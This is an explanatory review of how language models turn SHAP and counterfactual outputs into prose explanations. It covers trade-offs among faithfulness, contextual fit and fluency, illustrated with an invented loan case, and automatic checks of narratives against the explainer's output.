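# Faithfulness, contextual fit and fluency in explanations written by language models

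## How language models are used to explain predictions, and what is asked of the text

Banks, hospitals, schools and employers use machine-learning models to predict who will repay a loan, develop a disease, fail a course or quit a job. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways too complicated for anyone to follow by reading the model. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) builds methods for working out why a model produced a given output. Most of these methods produce tables and charts of numbers, which help data scientists but are of very little use to a loan applicant. Researchers have recently begun using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn these numbers into explanations in ordinary prose.

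The text should be faithful to the numbers, suit the reader and the question, and read well. It can meet one of these requirements and fail another badly.

### The chain from prediction to text

The *predictor* is the machine-learning model whose decision is to be explained. The *explainer* is a method that computes a technical explanation of the predictor's output. The *narrator* is the language model that puts this explanation into words, and the *reader* is whoever receives the result, such as an applicant, a doctor or an auditor. Giorgi and Silvestri (2025), in *eXplainable AI Narratives*, write this process as two formulas. For a predictor *f* and the data *x* on one case, an explainer *g* produces a technical explanation *e* = *g*(*f*, *x*). The narrator *h* then produces the text *h*(*p*, *x*, *e*), where *p* is the prompt, the written instructions to the language model.

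The predictor *f* does not appear in the second formula. The narrator receives only the case data and the explainer's output, so it cannot correct the explainer's mistakes.

A language model can also try to explain a predictor directly, or work out which explanation a user's question calls for. *LLMs for XAI* (2024) distinguishes both uses from rewording explanations that an established algorithm has already computed. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for personalised explanations, defends limiting the model to rewording. It cites experiments in which language models had to find the smallest change to an input that would flip a prediction. The models often changed too much or failed to flip the prediction at all, and a model that fails at this task should not be left to guess why an applicant was refused.

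SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the most widely used explainer. It assigns each input feature a number, the SHAP value, that measures how far the feature pushed a prediction up or down from the average prediction. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter, where the word "free" in an email pushes the prediction towards spam.

An invented loan application shows the arithmetic. A bank's predictor gives applicants an average default risk of 0.40 and gives one particular applicant 0.62. SHAP divides the difference of 0.22 among the applicant's features. The loan length of 48 months adds 0.14, a low account balance adds 0.11, and having no savings account subtracts 0.03. The parts sum exactly to the prediction:

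0.40 + 0.14 + 0.11 − 0.03 = 0.62

The loan length's SHAP value of 0.14 is an average over every order in which the applicant's features can be added. For each order, SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. This step can depend on which features were added earlier. If loan length is added first, it moves the prediction from 0.40 to 0.52, a step of 0.12. If the low balance is already in, loan length moves the prediction from 0.49 to 0.65, a step of 0.16, because the two features together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The missing savings account lowers the prediction by 0.03 whenever it is added. Loan length comes before balance in half of the orders, so its average step is 0.14. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who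 earned it.

Real data can produce signs like the minus on the missing savings account, which looks wrong because most people would expect savings to help. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found that "no or unknown savings" counted in applicants' favour in German Credit, a much-used collection of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. One possible reason is that the category combines people without savings with people whose savings the bank did not know about.

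A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. If the bank refuses loans above a risk of 0.50, one counterfactual for this applicant might be that with a loan of 24 months instead of 48, the predicted risk would have been 0.47 and the bank would have approved. Finding that prediction requires a new run of the predictor, because subtracting the SHAP value of 0.14 from 0.62 does not give the risk for a 24-month loan.

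The narrator usually receives much more than the explainer's output. Van den Bulck and colleagues wrote prompts that described the data set, explained what SHAP values mean, and listed the applicant's details beside the averages for accepted applicants. The prompts also gave the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three features with the largest SHAP values, followed by the writing task. For a real German Credit applicant who had asked for 48 months, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the repayment period as "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants". The average came from the applicant profile in the prompt, but the model added the word "dramatically" itself.

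Many systems produce a single text for each decision. SHAPstories, introduced in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), is an early example. Conversational XAI instead answers a user's questions in dialogue. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues object that one-off narratives are static and unconnected to what the user has just asked. In their experiment, they therefore added the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's question to the prompt, and they instructed the language model to rely only on the prompt.

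The difference affects content as well as tone. If the loan applicant asks whether a savings account would have helped, listing all three SHAP values would be accurate but would not answer the question. Even the relevant value, −0.03, does not strictly answer it, because the question is counterfactual.

### Three texts about one loan

The simplest way to put SHAP values into words is a *template*, a pre-written sentence with slots for computed values. For the loan it gives:

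> The predicted risk of default is 0.62. The average predicted risk is 0.40. The feature "loan length" (48 months) increased the risk by 0.14. The feature "account balance" (low) increased the risk by 0.11. The feature "savings account" (none) decreased the risk by 0.03.

A capable narrator might write:

> The model estimated your risk of default at 62%, compared with an average of 40% across applicants. The biggest factor was the 48-month loan term you requested, which raised the estimate considerably. Your low account balance raised it almost as much. Having no savings account lowered it slightly, but far too little to offset the other factors.

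A less reliable one might write:

> The model estimated your risk of default at 62%, compared with an average of 40% across applicants. The length of the loan raised the estimate most, since 48 months is a long time to keep up repayments. Your low account balance also raised it, as did your lack of a savings account, which would leave you with little to fall back on if your income dropped.

The false narrative is at least as smooth as the faithful one, and most readers would probably find it more convincing, but it is wrong about the effect of the savings account. A correctly programmed template cannot make this mistake because it copies the sign of each effect from the SHAP table. An applicant who believed the false narrative might open a savings account before applying again, which, judging by the SHAP value, would not help and could hurt.

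Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement, which sounds reasonable but contradicts the explainer's output, a *plausible falsehood*. Their German Credit narratives contained this error. Three favourable values in that data set sound unfavourable: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, never described these values correctly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 80 to 94% of cases.

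The remark about having little to fall back on is an *added reason*, meaning the narrator used general knowledge to explain why a feature matters. Added reasons are often included by design. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) instructed their narrators to suggest briefly why each feature could have had its effect. In one example, about predicting a football award, the narrator wrote that a high number of fouls lowers a team's chances because people dislike aggressive play. SHAP's output included the effect of the fouls but nothing about what people like.

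### Terms that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "accurate", "faithful" and "correct" loosely, and the loan shows why it pays to keep several properties apart.

| Property | What the text has to match | A failure in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the explainer | The SHAP values, with their signs and order of size | "Having no savings account raised your risk" |
| Faithfulness to the predictor | What actually made the predictor output 0.62 | The text repeats the SHAP values correctly, but SHAP has misjudged the predictor |
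| Factual accuracy | The truth of everything in the text, background claims included | "No bank lends for longer than 36 months" |
| Completeness | The whole of the explainer's output | The text leaves out the account balance |
| Plausibility | What a reader finds believable | "Having no savings account worked in your favour" |

The example of a plausibility failure comes from the faithful narrative. When an explainer's output is surprising, some readers will think a correct report of it is a mistake.

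Faithfulness to the explainer is the easiest of these properties to check, because the text can be compared with the SHAP table. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, look for errors in a feature's value, the direction of its effect and its rank among the other features. They acknowledge that this check assumes the explainer is fully faithful to the predictor. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, set a harder standard, under which a faithful explanation represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. A narrative can match the SHAP table perfectly and still fail this standard, because SHAP itself has faults.

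The test for completeness depends on what the narrator receives. Van den Bulck and colleagues count a narrative as complete if it mentions the three features with the largest SHAP values. Their German Credit predictor used seventeen features, so a complete narrative may omit fourteen of them. For counterfactuals, Vineis and colleagues require the text to mention every feature that the counterfactual changes. This stricter rule is sensible because a reader who makes only some of the changes may not get the changed decision.

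The meanings of the labels vary between papers, so two studies that report results under the same heading may have measured different things. Bilal and colleagues use "factual accuracy" for agreement with real-world information. Feustel and colleagues told their raters to mark any content from outside the supplied material as incorrect, however reasonable it sounded. The remark about having little to fall back on could pass as factually accurate by the first standard but would fail the second. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues describe "plausibility" as how convincing an explanation is to a user, whereas He and Martens tie it to logical consistency and agreement with domain knowledge.

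Fluency is how natural and well connected a text reads. Some authors use the word only for single sentences and use "coherence" for the text as a whole. He and Martens count grammar, flow and logical order as parts of coherence. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, want more than smooth sentences. They distinguish a description, which lists features and their effects, from a narrative, which has a continuous structure, causal links, fluent language and varied vocabulary. They present one set of SHAP values for a credit decision in both forms. Their narrative describes the model as starting with the credit amount and then moving on to the applicant's age. The narrator added this sequence, since SHAP values have no order in time.

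Contextual fit is how well the text suits the question, the conversation so far, the reader and the domain. Vineis and colleagues describe fit to the reader on four scales from 0 to 1: how technical the text is, how long it is, how deeply it analyses interactions between features, and how much it advises on what to do next. Patients and clinicians start from different settings and then adjust them through feedback. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) criticises earlier systems because they tend to choose the evidence, frame it for a particular audience, word it and check the result in a single step, which makes it hard to tell where an error came in.

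*A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models* (Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic review of the field, sorts methods for evaluating these texts into three dimensions. He and Martens summarise them as faithfulness to the explainer, linguistic quality (such as fluency) and usefulness to people, which includes how well the text fits the way its reader thinks. According to Van den Bulck and colleagues, faithfulness here covers both accuracy and completeness, and researchers measure it most often.

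The review covers only language models that translate an existing explanation, so its three dimensions do not include faithfulness to the predictor. Contextual fit comes mostly under usefulness, but a text may match a requested style exactly without telling the reader anything useful about the loan.

### From data reports to language models

Most of today's requirements for written explanations were set out before language models could meet them. Researchers in data-to-text generation had long built programs that wrote reports from tables of data, such as weather forecasts from meteorological readings. Reiter (2019) applied that experience to XAI in *Natural Language Generation Challenges For Explainable AI*. He argued that an explanation needs a purpose, a target reader and a good narrative and causal structure, and that it should point out where uncertainty or poor data affect the output.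 In a blog post that year, he listed evaluation, narrative and "conceptual alignment" (matching a model's features to the concepts people use) among the main challenges.

In 2023 Burton and colleagues fine-tuned small language models such as T5 and BART on examples of the task. The resulting texts summarised the explainer's output and, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues note, added no outside knowledge. GPT-4 and other large general models could then do the task from a prompt, without special training. They also added context and reasoning that no explainer had computed. Their texts were more readable but could contain plausible falsehoods.

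### The right to an explanation

When a bank turns someone down, the explanation is often their main means of understanding and contesting the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act now gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, education and employment. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. That person can obtain from the organisation using the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, wording of July 2026).

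It is not clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. Before the Act's 2026 amendment, Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the main high-risk duties, but the law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that dates the amendment did not specifically change stay the same. The new timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the face of the text it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is postponed. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is "high-risk" under Article 86 until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly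 to Annex III and that the legislature did not change the article's date.

Article 86 does not mention language models or define "clear" or "meaningful", but a bank would struggle to satisfy it with only a SHAP table, which a lay applicant cannot interpret. The false narrative about the savings account is clear, but it misstates one of the elements of the decision. "Main elements" leaves room to omit minor features, so the bank may not have to mention the savings account at all. If it does, it has to state the direction of the account's effect correctly. The applicant is entitled to an account of the decision itself, so a narrative that agrees with the SHAP table is enough only if the table describes the predictor correctly.

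## Why the goals pull against each other: the theoretical arguments

In the loan example, the false narrative was fluent and the template was correct but stiff. A single unreliable language model could explain that, but the example also illustrates five general reasons to expect faithfulness, fit and fluency to conflict. Better models or inputs would remove some of these conflicts, while others affect any text short enough for an applicant to read.

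### Limited space, added reasons and vague words

A letter to an applicant has to be short. The template uses about eleven words for each feature, so reporting all seventeen features of the German Credit predictor would take almost 190. Suppose the bank allows 100 words. The prediction and the average take 13, which leaves room for seven features. If the bank adds 30 words of apology and legal disclaimer, only five fit, so the letter reports less of the SHAP table.

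The shorter letter is less complete, and it can mislead even if everything in it is true. If it leaves out the savings account, its figures no longer add up (0.40 + 0.14 + 0.11 is 0.65, not 0.62), and the applicant never learns that anything counted in their favour.

Reporting everything can also obscure the main reason for a decision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, describes a "dilution effect". Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly study hours, which were either 3 or 31. When the description also contained irrelevant details, people predicted higher grades for the 3-hour student and lower grades for the 31-hour student. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said they had picked the details at random. Readers apparently assume that whatever an explanation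 mentions is relevant, so a letter covering seventeen features could leave the applicant less sure that the length of the loan was the main problem.

A second conflict arises because a story has to connect the contributions that a SHAP table only lists. Reiter gives the example of a model that predicts a 6% chance that John will develop lung cancer within six years. He argues that the most accurate explanation just lists the inputs, such as John's age (67), his 50 years of smoking a pack a day and his lack of any family history of the disease. Readers will probably understand the explanation better if it says that John has smoked for 50 years, *so* he may develop cancer *even though* he has no family history. The linking words sort the facts into reasons for and against, which the model never does. Reiter accepts this loss of accuracy to make the explanation clearer.

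Some connections are safe to state because the narrator can compute them from the SHAP values. In the credit example from Cedro and Martens, the credit amount has a SHAP value of +0.13, and four other features have values of −0.12, −0.04, −0.03 and −0.03. Their narrative states that the four together outweigh the credit amount, which is correct because they sum to −0.22. In the loan narrative, "far too little to offset the other factors" is also safe, since 0.03 is much less than 0.25. But the remark that 48 months is a long time to keep up repayments adds a reason that cannot be checked against the SHAP table.

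A preference for stories can also enter the scoring. Cedro and Martens propose to measure how continuous a text is by shuffling its sentences and recording how much its perplexity rises. Perplexity (PPL) measures how hard a language model finds a text to predict:

continuity = (PPL of shuffled text − PPL of original text) / PPL of original text

Shuffling damages a story but barely affects a list. However, a high score is partly due to links the narrator supplied, such as the invented sequence in the credit narrative.

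Language models may have learned from people to embellish their explanations. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three raters examine 200 answers by GPT-4. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of them, and illustrative elements such as examples in 86 of those 137. The paper gives the example of a person who explains 12 ÷ 4 by sharing a pizza of twelve slices among four people. The pizza helps the listener but doesn't describe how the speaker did the sum. The raters judged none of GPT-4's explanations of its own answers misleading, so the study documents a style of explaining rather than a rate of error. In a letter about a loan decision, though, a reader could easily mistake an illustration for part of the bank's calculation.

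The third conflict concerns words such as "large" and "long", which imply a comparison. Reiter points out that people naturally think in such terms, and he quotes an oil company's report of "minor amounts" of water in a well. The report's readers were geologists and engineers who knew what counted as minor. A loan applicant has no such standard, and if the prompt contains only the applicant's own details, the narrator has no basis for judging whether 48 months is long. It would be long for a car loan in some countries and very short for a mortgage.

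He and Martens address this by putting each feature's average in the prompt. Their sample table, from a football data set, shows that an average may not be enough. It lists 12 attempts against an average of 12.5, with a SHAP value of −0.120. A narrator explaining such a strong negative effect might well write "a low number of attempts", but 12 is only slightly below average. To choose the right word, the narrator would also need a measure of how much the number usually varies. Designers can easily supply one, so this conflict comes mostly from poor inputs. Even with better inputs, putting numbers into words loses some precision. "Raised the estimate considerably" is consistent with a SHAP value of 0.14, but a reader couldn't recover 0.14 from it.

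### The most probable sentence

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Its training makes familiar statements likely, and in ordinary writing a lack of savings is bad news for a borrower. An ideal narrator would choose the most probable text among those that do not contradict the table:

*t*\* = argmax *P*(*t* | *p*, *x*, *e*), over all texts *t* that do not contradict *e*

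Here *p* is the prompt, *x* the applicant's data and *e* the SHAP table. Real systems usually sample from the probabilities instead of always taking the top option, but the simplified version is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a weak narrator has these options for the savings account:

| Option | Probability | Contradicts the table? |
|---|---|---|
| "Having no savings account raised your risk." | 0.55 | Yes |
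| No mention of savings | 0.25 | No |
| "Having no savings account lowered your risk slightly." | 0.15 | No |
| "The feature 'savings account' (none) decreased the risk by 0.03." | 0.05 | No |

With no requirements, the narrator writes the false sentence. If the designers rule out contradictions, it doesn't mention savings at all. If they also require it to mention savings, it writes the true sentence, which has a probability of only 0.15. Each requirement removes options, and removing options can never raise the highest probability among those left. To the extent that probability measures fluency, requiring faithfulness and completeness each make the text less fluent in this example.

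The price depends on the narrator. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) splits the probability of a translation *y* of a source text *x* into two factors:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *y*) × *p*(*y*)

The factor *p*(*y*) represents fluency and *p*(*x* | *y*) represents accuracy. In the loan example, suppose the source *x* is the minus sign in the SHAP table, and ordinary writing gives "raised" a probability of 0.8 and "lowered" 0.2. A narrator that reads tables well might give the minus sign a probability of 0.9 given "lowered" and 0.1 given "raised". The products are 0.18 for "lowered" and 0.08 for "raised", so the correct word scores higher. For a narrator that reads tables less reliably, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3. The products are then 0.14 and 0.24, so the wrong word scores higher.

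So a narrator can take the table into account and still contradict it, if its general knowledge outweighs what it reads. The results for GPT-4o mini, which never described German Credit's odd-looking values correctly, fit this pattern. Sample texts in the prompt can also shift the probabilities. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, starts from a similar hypothesis that when a model explains in English how it handled a text in another language, the explanation may become more fluent but less faithful to the original wording. A stronger narrator would probably remove the conflict, at least for the savings account.

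### Writing to please the reader

A fifth conflict can arise even with an excellent narrator, if its designers reward it for the wrong thing. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Persuasion in this sense includes harmless changes, such as shortening an explanation so that people can follow it.

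One of Herman's formulas shows how accommodation can turn into falsehood. It penalises an explanation for departing from what users expect, weighted by their "conviction" *C*, a number from 0 to 1 for how far they trust their own judgement over the explanation. The idea carries over to a single effect. The savings account has a SHAP value of −0.03, and suppose the applicant expects +0.05. The system reports the value *v* that minimises

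(*v* + 0.03)² + *C* × (*v* − 0.05)²

The reported effect is −0.03 at *C* = 0, zero at *C* = 0.6 and +0.01 at *C* = 1, so its sign changes.

Herman proposes writing such a term openly so that designers can control it. The greater danger is that evaluation by users has the same effect unintentionally. If researchers rank explanation systems by how much users trust or understand them, publish the top scorers and build on those, the methods gradually come to reflect human preferences. As an example of such a preference, Miller cites Lombrozo's experiments, in which people tended to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease even when the figures made a combination of diseases more likely. A bank that ranked its letters by how much applicants trusted or understood them might well choose the false one about savings.

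Herman's main remedy is for designers to produce a fully descriptive explanation first and then adapt it to the reader. They can then compare the two versions to see what was lost in the adaptation. The chain from SHAP table to narrator follows the same order, although *Who Are You Explaining To?* objects that most systems combine the later steps.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a related distinction between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness to the predictor. Most later work cites this distinction. In the paper's hypothetical example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction, and this may be the worst possible outcome. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera,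 2025) adds factual accuracy, under the name "truthfulness", as a separate requirement.

Jacovi and Goldberg give three arguments against using plausibility as a stand-in for faithfulness:

- People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. If they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.
- Comparing explanations with correct answers does not help, because a method should also explain the model's mistakes. If the refused applicant would in fact have repaid, a faithful explanation has to describe bad reasoning.
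- Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) criticises a training method that rewards explanations for supporting the correct answer, because this favours plausible explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' predictions were wrong.

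These arguments concern faithfulness to the predictor, but for faithfulness to the explainer, the judgement of anyone who can read a SHAP table is good evidence. A narrative can also match its table exactly, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can match a complex model exactly, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must deviate from it somewhere. They call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

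They did not say how to measure those degrees. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. That would count against the false loan narrative, which leads its reader to expect that opening a savings account would lower the risk score. But other tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

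### The trade-off curve

Research on translation offers a more exact way to describe these conflicts. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd. The writer of a loan letter faces the same choice between "raised the estimate considerably" and "increased the risk by 0.14, averaged over every order of adding the features".

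They define a curve *A*(*N*), the best accuracy that any system can achieve if its naturalness is at least *N*. The curve never rises as *N* increases, because a higher minimum leaves fewer systems to choose from. If the measure of naturalness meets a mild condition, the curve is also concave, so each equal increase in *N* lowers the best accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

The theorem alone does not prove a conflict, because a flat curve also never rises. Flamich and colleagues therefore add an argument based on what "natural" means. They accept that many individual translations are both accurate and fluent, but their standard applies to the output as a whole. A system is perfectly natural if no critic could distinguish that output from ordinary text in the language. In the bank example, every letter could read well and the collection could still stand out, because the claim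 that a lack of savings lowers the risk appears far more often in these letters than in ordinary writing about loans. A perfectly accurate system would be perfectly natural only if its output happened to match ordinary text exactly, which they consider extremely unlikely.

The bank could choose a different comparison text. Flamich and colleagues leave that choice to their theory's user. They argue that in translation the comparison text should not depend on the source, but allow that such dependence may make sense elsewhere. If the bank compares its letters with good human-written accounts of what this predictor did, those accounts will also include surprising effects, and the tradeoff could disappear.

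The curve also explains why studies can disagree about whether the goals conflict. A poor system, far below the curve, can improve on both goals at once, but near the curve, improving on one means getting worse on the other. In human ratings from a 2024 translation competition, Flamich and colleagues found that accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems and moved in opposite directions among the best, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* reports that the two qualities correlate negatively among translations of the same passage but positively across a whole collection. A study that pools many loans could therefore find that fluent narratives are more faithful because some loans are easier to explain, even if the two goals conflict for every applicant.

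To tell whether a new method moves along the curve or improves on it, researchers need a control. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built one for automatic summaries, where the easiest way to be faithful is to copy the source. They sorted the training examples into four groups by how much the summaries copied and trained the same model, BART, on each group. This gave four control systems that differed in copying but had no special means of improving faithfulness. For 200 articles, three people per summary then judged whether the article supported it. On Gigaword, a set of news headlines, the results were:

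| System | Words copied from the source (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Control 2 | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Control 3 | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Control 4 | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

Loss Truncation, an existing method that drops training examples that are very hard for the model to fit, beats ordinary BART by almost four points, but it also copies more. A straight line between controls 3 and 4 gives about 87.8% at the same level of copying, so the method gains nothing over the controls. Ladhak and colleagues' selector beats ordinary BART by less than one point while copying far less. The controls would reach only about 81.7% at that level of copying, about 2.5 points below the selector. That is a small margin on 200 articles, but the selector also beat the controls on a second data set.

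Each of the four controls writes a summary, and the selector picks the one that copies least among those that an automatic checker accepts as faithful. When human judgements replaced the checker, the same kind of selection reached 98% faithfulness with only 63.6% copying. The systems could already write summaries that were both faithful and freely worded, but mostly lacked a reliable way to identify them. Copying is only a rough counterpart to stiff wording in a loan letter, but the method would transfer. A study claiming that a new narrator is more faithful should compare it with an ordinary narrator told to stay equally close to the template.

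### The case against a conflict

A good explanation is still possible despite these conflicts. The capable narrator's text about the loan agreed with the SHAP table, addressed the applicant's question and read well, and the bank needs only one such text for each decision.

Miller's review supports a stronger objection, that a faithful account is not yet an explanation unless it also fits the context. He argues that listing an event's causes is only causal attribution, and that explaining means selecting the causes that matter to a particular person's question. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and rarely expect a complete list of causes. They also adjust their explanations to the listener. When Slugoski and colleagues asked people to explain why a boy called George had assaulted someone at school, participants mentioned whatever they thought the listener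 did not already know.

On this view, some of the supposed conflict comes from answering the wrong question. An applicant who asks why the bank refused usually wants to know why it refused instead of approving. The bank can reply with the counterfactual that it would have approved a 24-month loan. That answer is short, natural and relevant, and it leaves out nothing the applicant asked for. It is also true if the bank has checked it by rerunning the predictor.

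*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes what happens when an explanation lacks contextual fit. In a scenario adapted from studies of older adults, 72-year-old Margaret asks her health app why it raised a concern. It replies with her fatigue frequency, her average blood pressure and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the message twice, puts down the phone and does not mention it at her next doctor's appointment. Mathur and Desai call the explanation technically accurate but "conversationally inert". A rejected applicant who receives a SHAP table may likewise do nothing and lose the chance to contest a mistake.

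Margaret's case shows that accuracy is not enough, but it is still necessary. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The answer fits the conversation perfectly, but David cannot know whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. The philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which Miller recommends, also include not saying what one believes to be false.

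Selecting only part of an explanation also has drawbacks. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Correct and complete explanations gave people the best understanding of the system but took the most effort. Correct but incomplete ones were the least popular and prompted more requests for clarification. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to be correct, be complete and not overwhelm people, and Miller notes that the last aim conflicts with the other two. This conflict is easier to manage in a conversation, where the applicant can ask for the rest, than in a single letter.

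The savings account is still the hardest case for anyone who denies that the goals conflict. A good narrator can report its odd effect fluently, but some applicants will not believe it. To convince them, the letter would have to explain the effect, perhaps by saying that the category combines people who have no savings with people whose savings are unknown. That reason is not in the SHAP table, so the narrator can only guess at it until someone investigates the data. Meanwhile, the bank can report the effect without a reason and risk disbelief, or leave it out.

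## Automatic checks of the text against the explainer's output

A bank that mentions savings accounts in its letters needs to know whether the letters state the direction of the effect correctly. Checking thousands of letters against their SHAP tables by hand would cost too much, and a program cannot directly compare free prose with a table of numbers. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore use a second language model, the *extractor*, to turn each narrative back into a table.

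### From text back to table

The extractor receives the narrative, a description of the data set and a list of the predictor's features, but not the SHAP values, so it cannot copy the right answers. For each feature in the narrative, it records the rank that the text implies, the direction of the effect, the feature's value if the text gives one, and any added reason, condensed to one sentence. An ordinary program then compares the ranks, directions and values with the data given to the narrator.

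For the false loan narrative, in which a lack of savings raised the risk, the comparison would look like this:

| Feature | Rank (text / table) | Effect on risk (text / table) | Value (text / data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 1 / 1 | raised / raised | 48 months / 48 months |
| Account balance | 2 / 2 | raised / raised | low / low |
| Savings account | 3 / 3 | raised / lowered | none / none |

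Ranks, directions and values each get their own accuracy score:

accuracy = (1 / *m*) × Σ δ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ⱼ\*)

Here *x*ⱼ is what the extractor found for feature *j*, *x*ⱼ\* is the correct entry, and δ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the *m* features for which the text states the quantity. The false narrative has a direction accuracy of (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 67%, and scores 100% on both rank and value. Averaging the three scores would give 89%, which is high for a letter that could lead an applicant to open a useless savings account.

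Because the formula divides by *m*, a narrator is not penalized for leaving a feature out. If the false narrative had not mentioned savings, its direction accuracy would have been 2 out of 2. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues chose this rule for values so that narrators could score well without filling their texts with numbers, but it means that completeness needs a separate measure. Rank accuracy is stricter, because swapping two neighbouring features counts as two errors even if their SHAP values are almost equal.

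*Who Are You Explaining To?* uses a variant of this check. Its extractor finds each feature in the text and searches the surrounding words for a value, a direction and a rank. This ties each claim to a particular passage, but it could miss a direction that the narrator states a few sentences later.

### How reliable is the extractor?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, on narratives about football awards, German Credit applications and students' grades. They produced texts with known errors by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before passing the table to the narrator. The check flagged all 60 of these narratives.

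They also wrote 60 narratives themselves from correct tables. The check flagged eight, seven of which contained a mistake or a phrase that left a rank or direction unclear. If the 52 narratives that passed were correct, as the researchers assumed, the check wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct narratives.

The shuffled tables were an easy test. Shuffling usually creates several errors in one text, and the check needed to find only one of them, so the result does not show how often it would miss a single wrong direction like the one in the loan letter. A later test by Van den Bulck and colleagues is more informative. They compared the output of a different extractor, Grok 4.20, with 100 narratives by hand and found it completely right for 94. The six errors included only one wrong direction, out of about 300 directions in total. That error rate of 0.3% hardly matters for a narrator that gets a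 quarter of its directions wrong, but it matters for the best narrators, which get only one or two in a hundred wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference they reported.

On ordinary tables, language models in 2024 already reported directions about as reliably as the researchers who wrote the narratives by hand. The researchers' direction accuracy was about 97%, and the four models in the same study scored between 96% and nearly 100%. The researchers did better on rank, with 94 to 97% against the models' 82 to 91%.

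### Perplexity and similarity to human texts

The extractor also collects the added reasons, but the SHAP table has nothing to compare them with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score them by perplexity, on the theory that a language model will find an unreasonable claim improbable. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, perplexity is

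PPL = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

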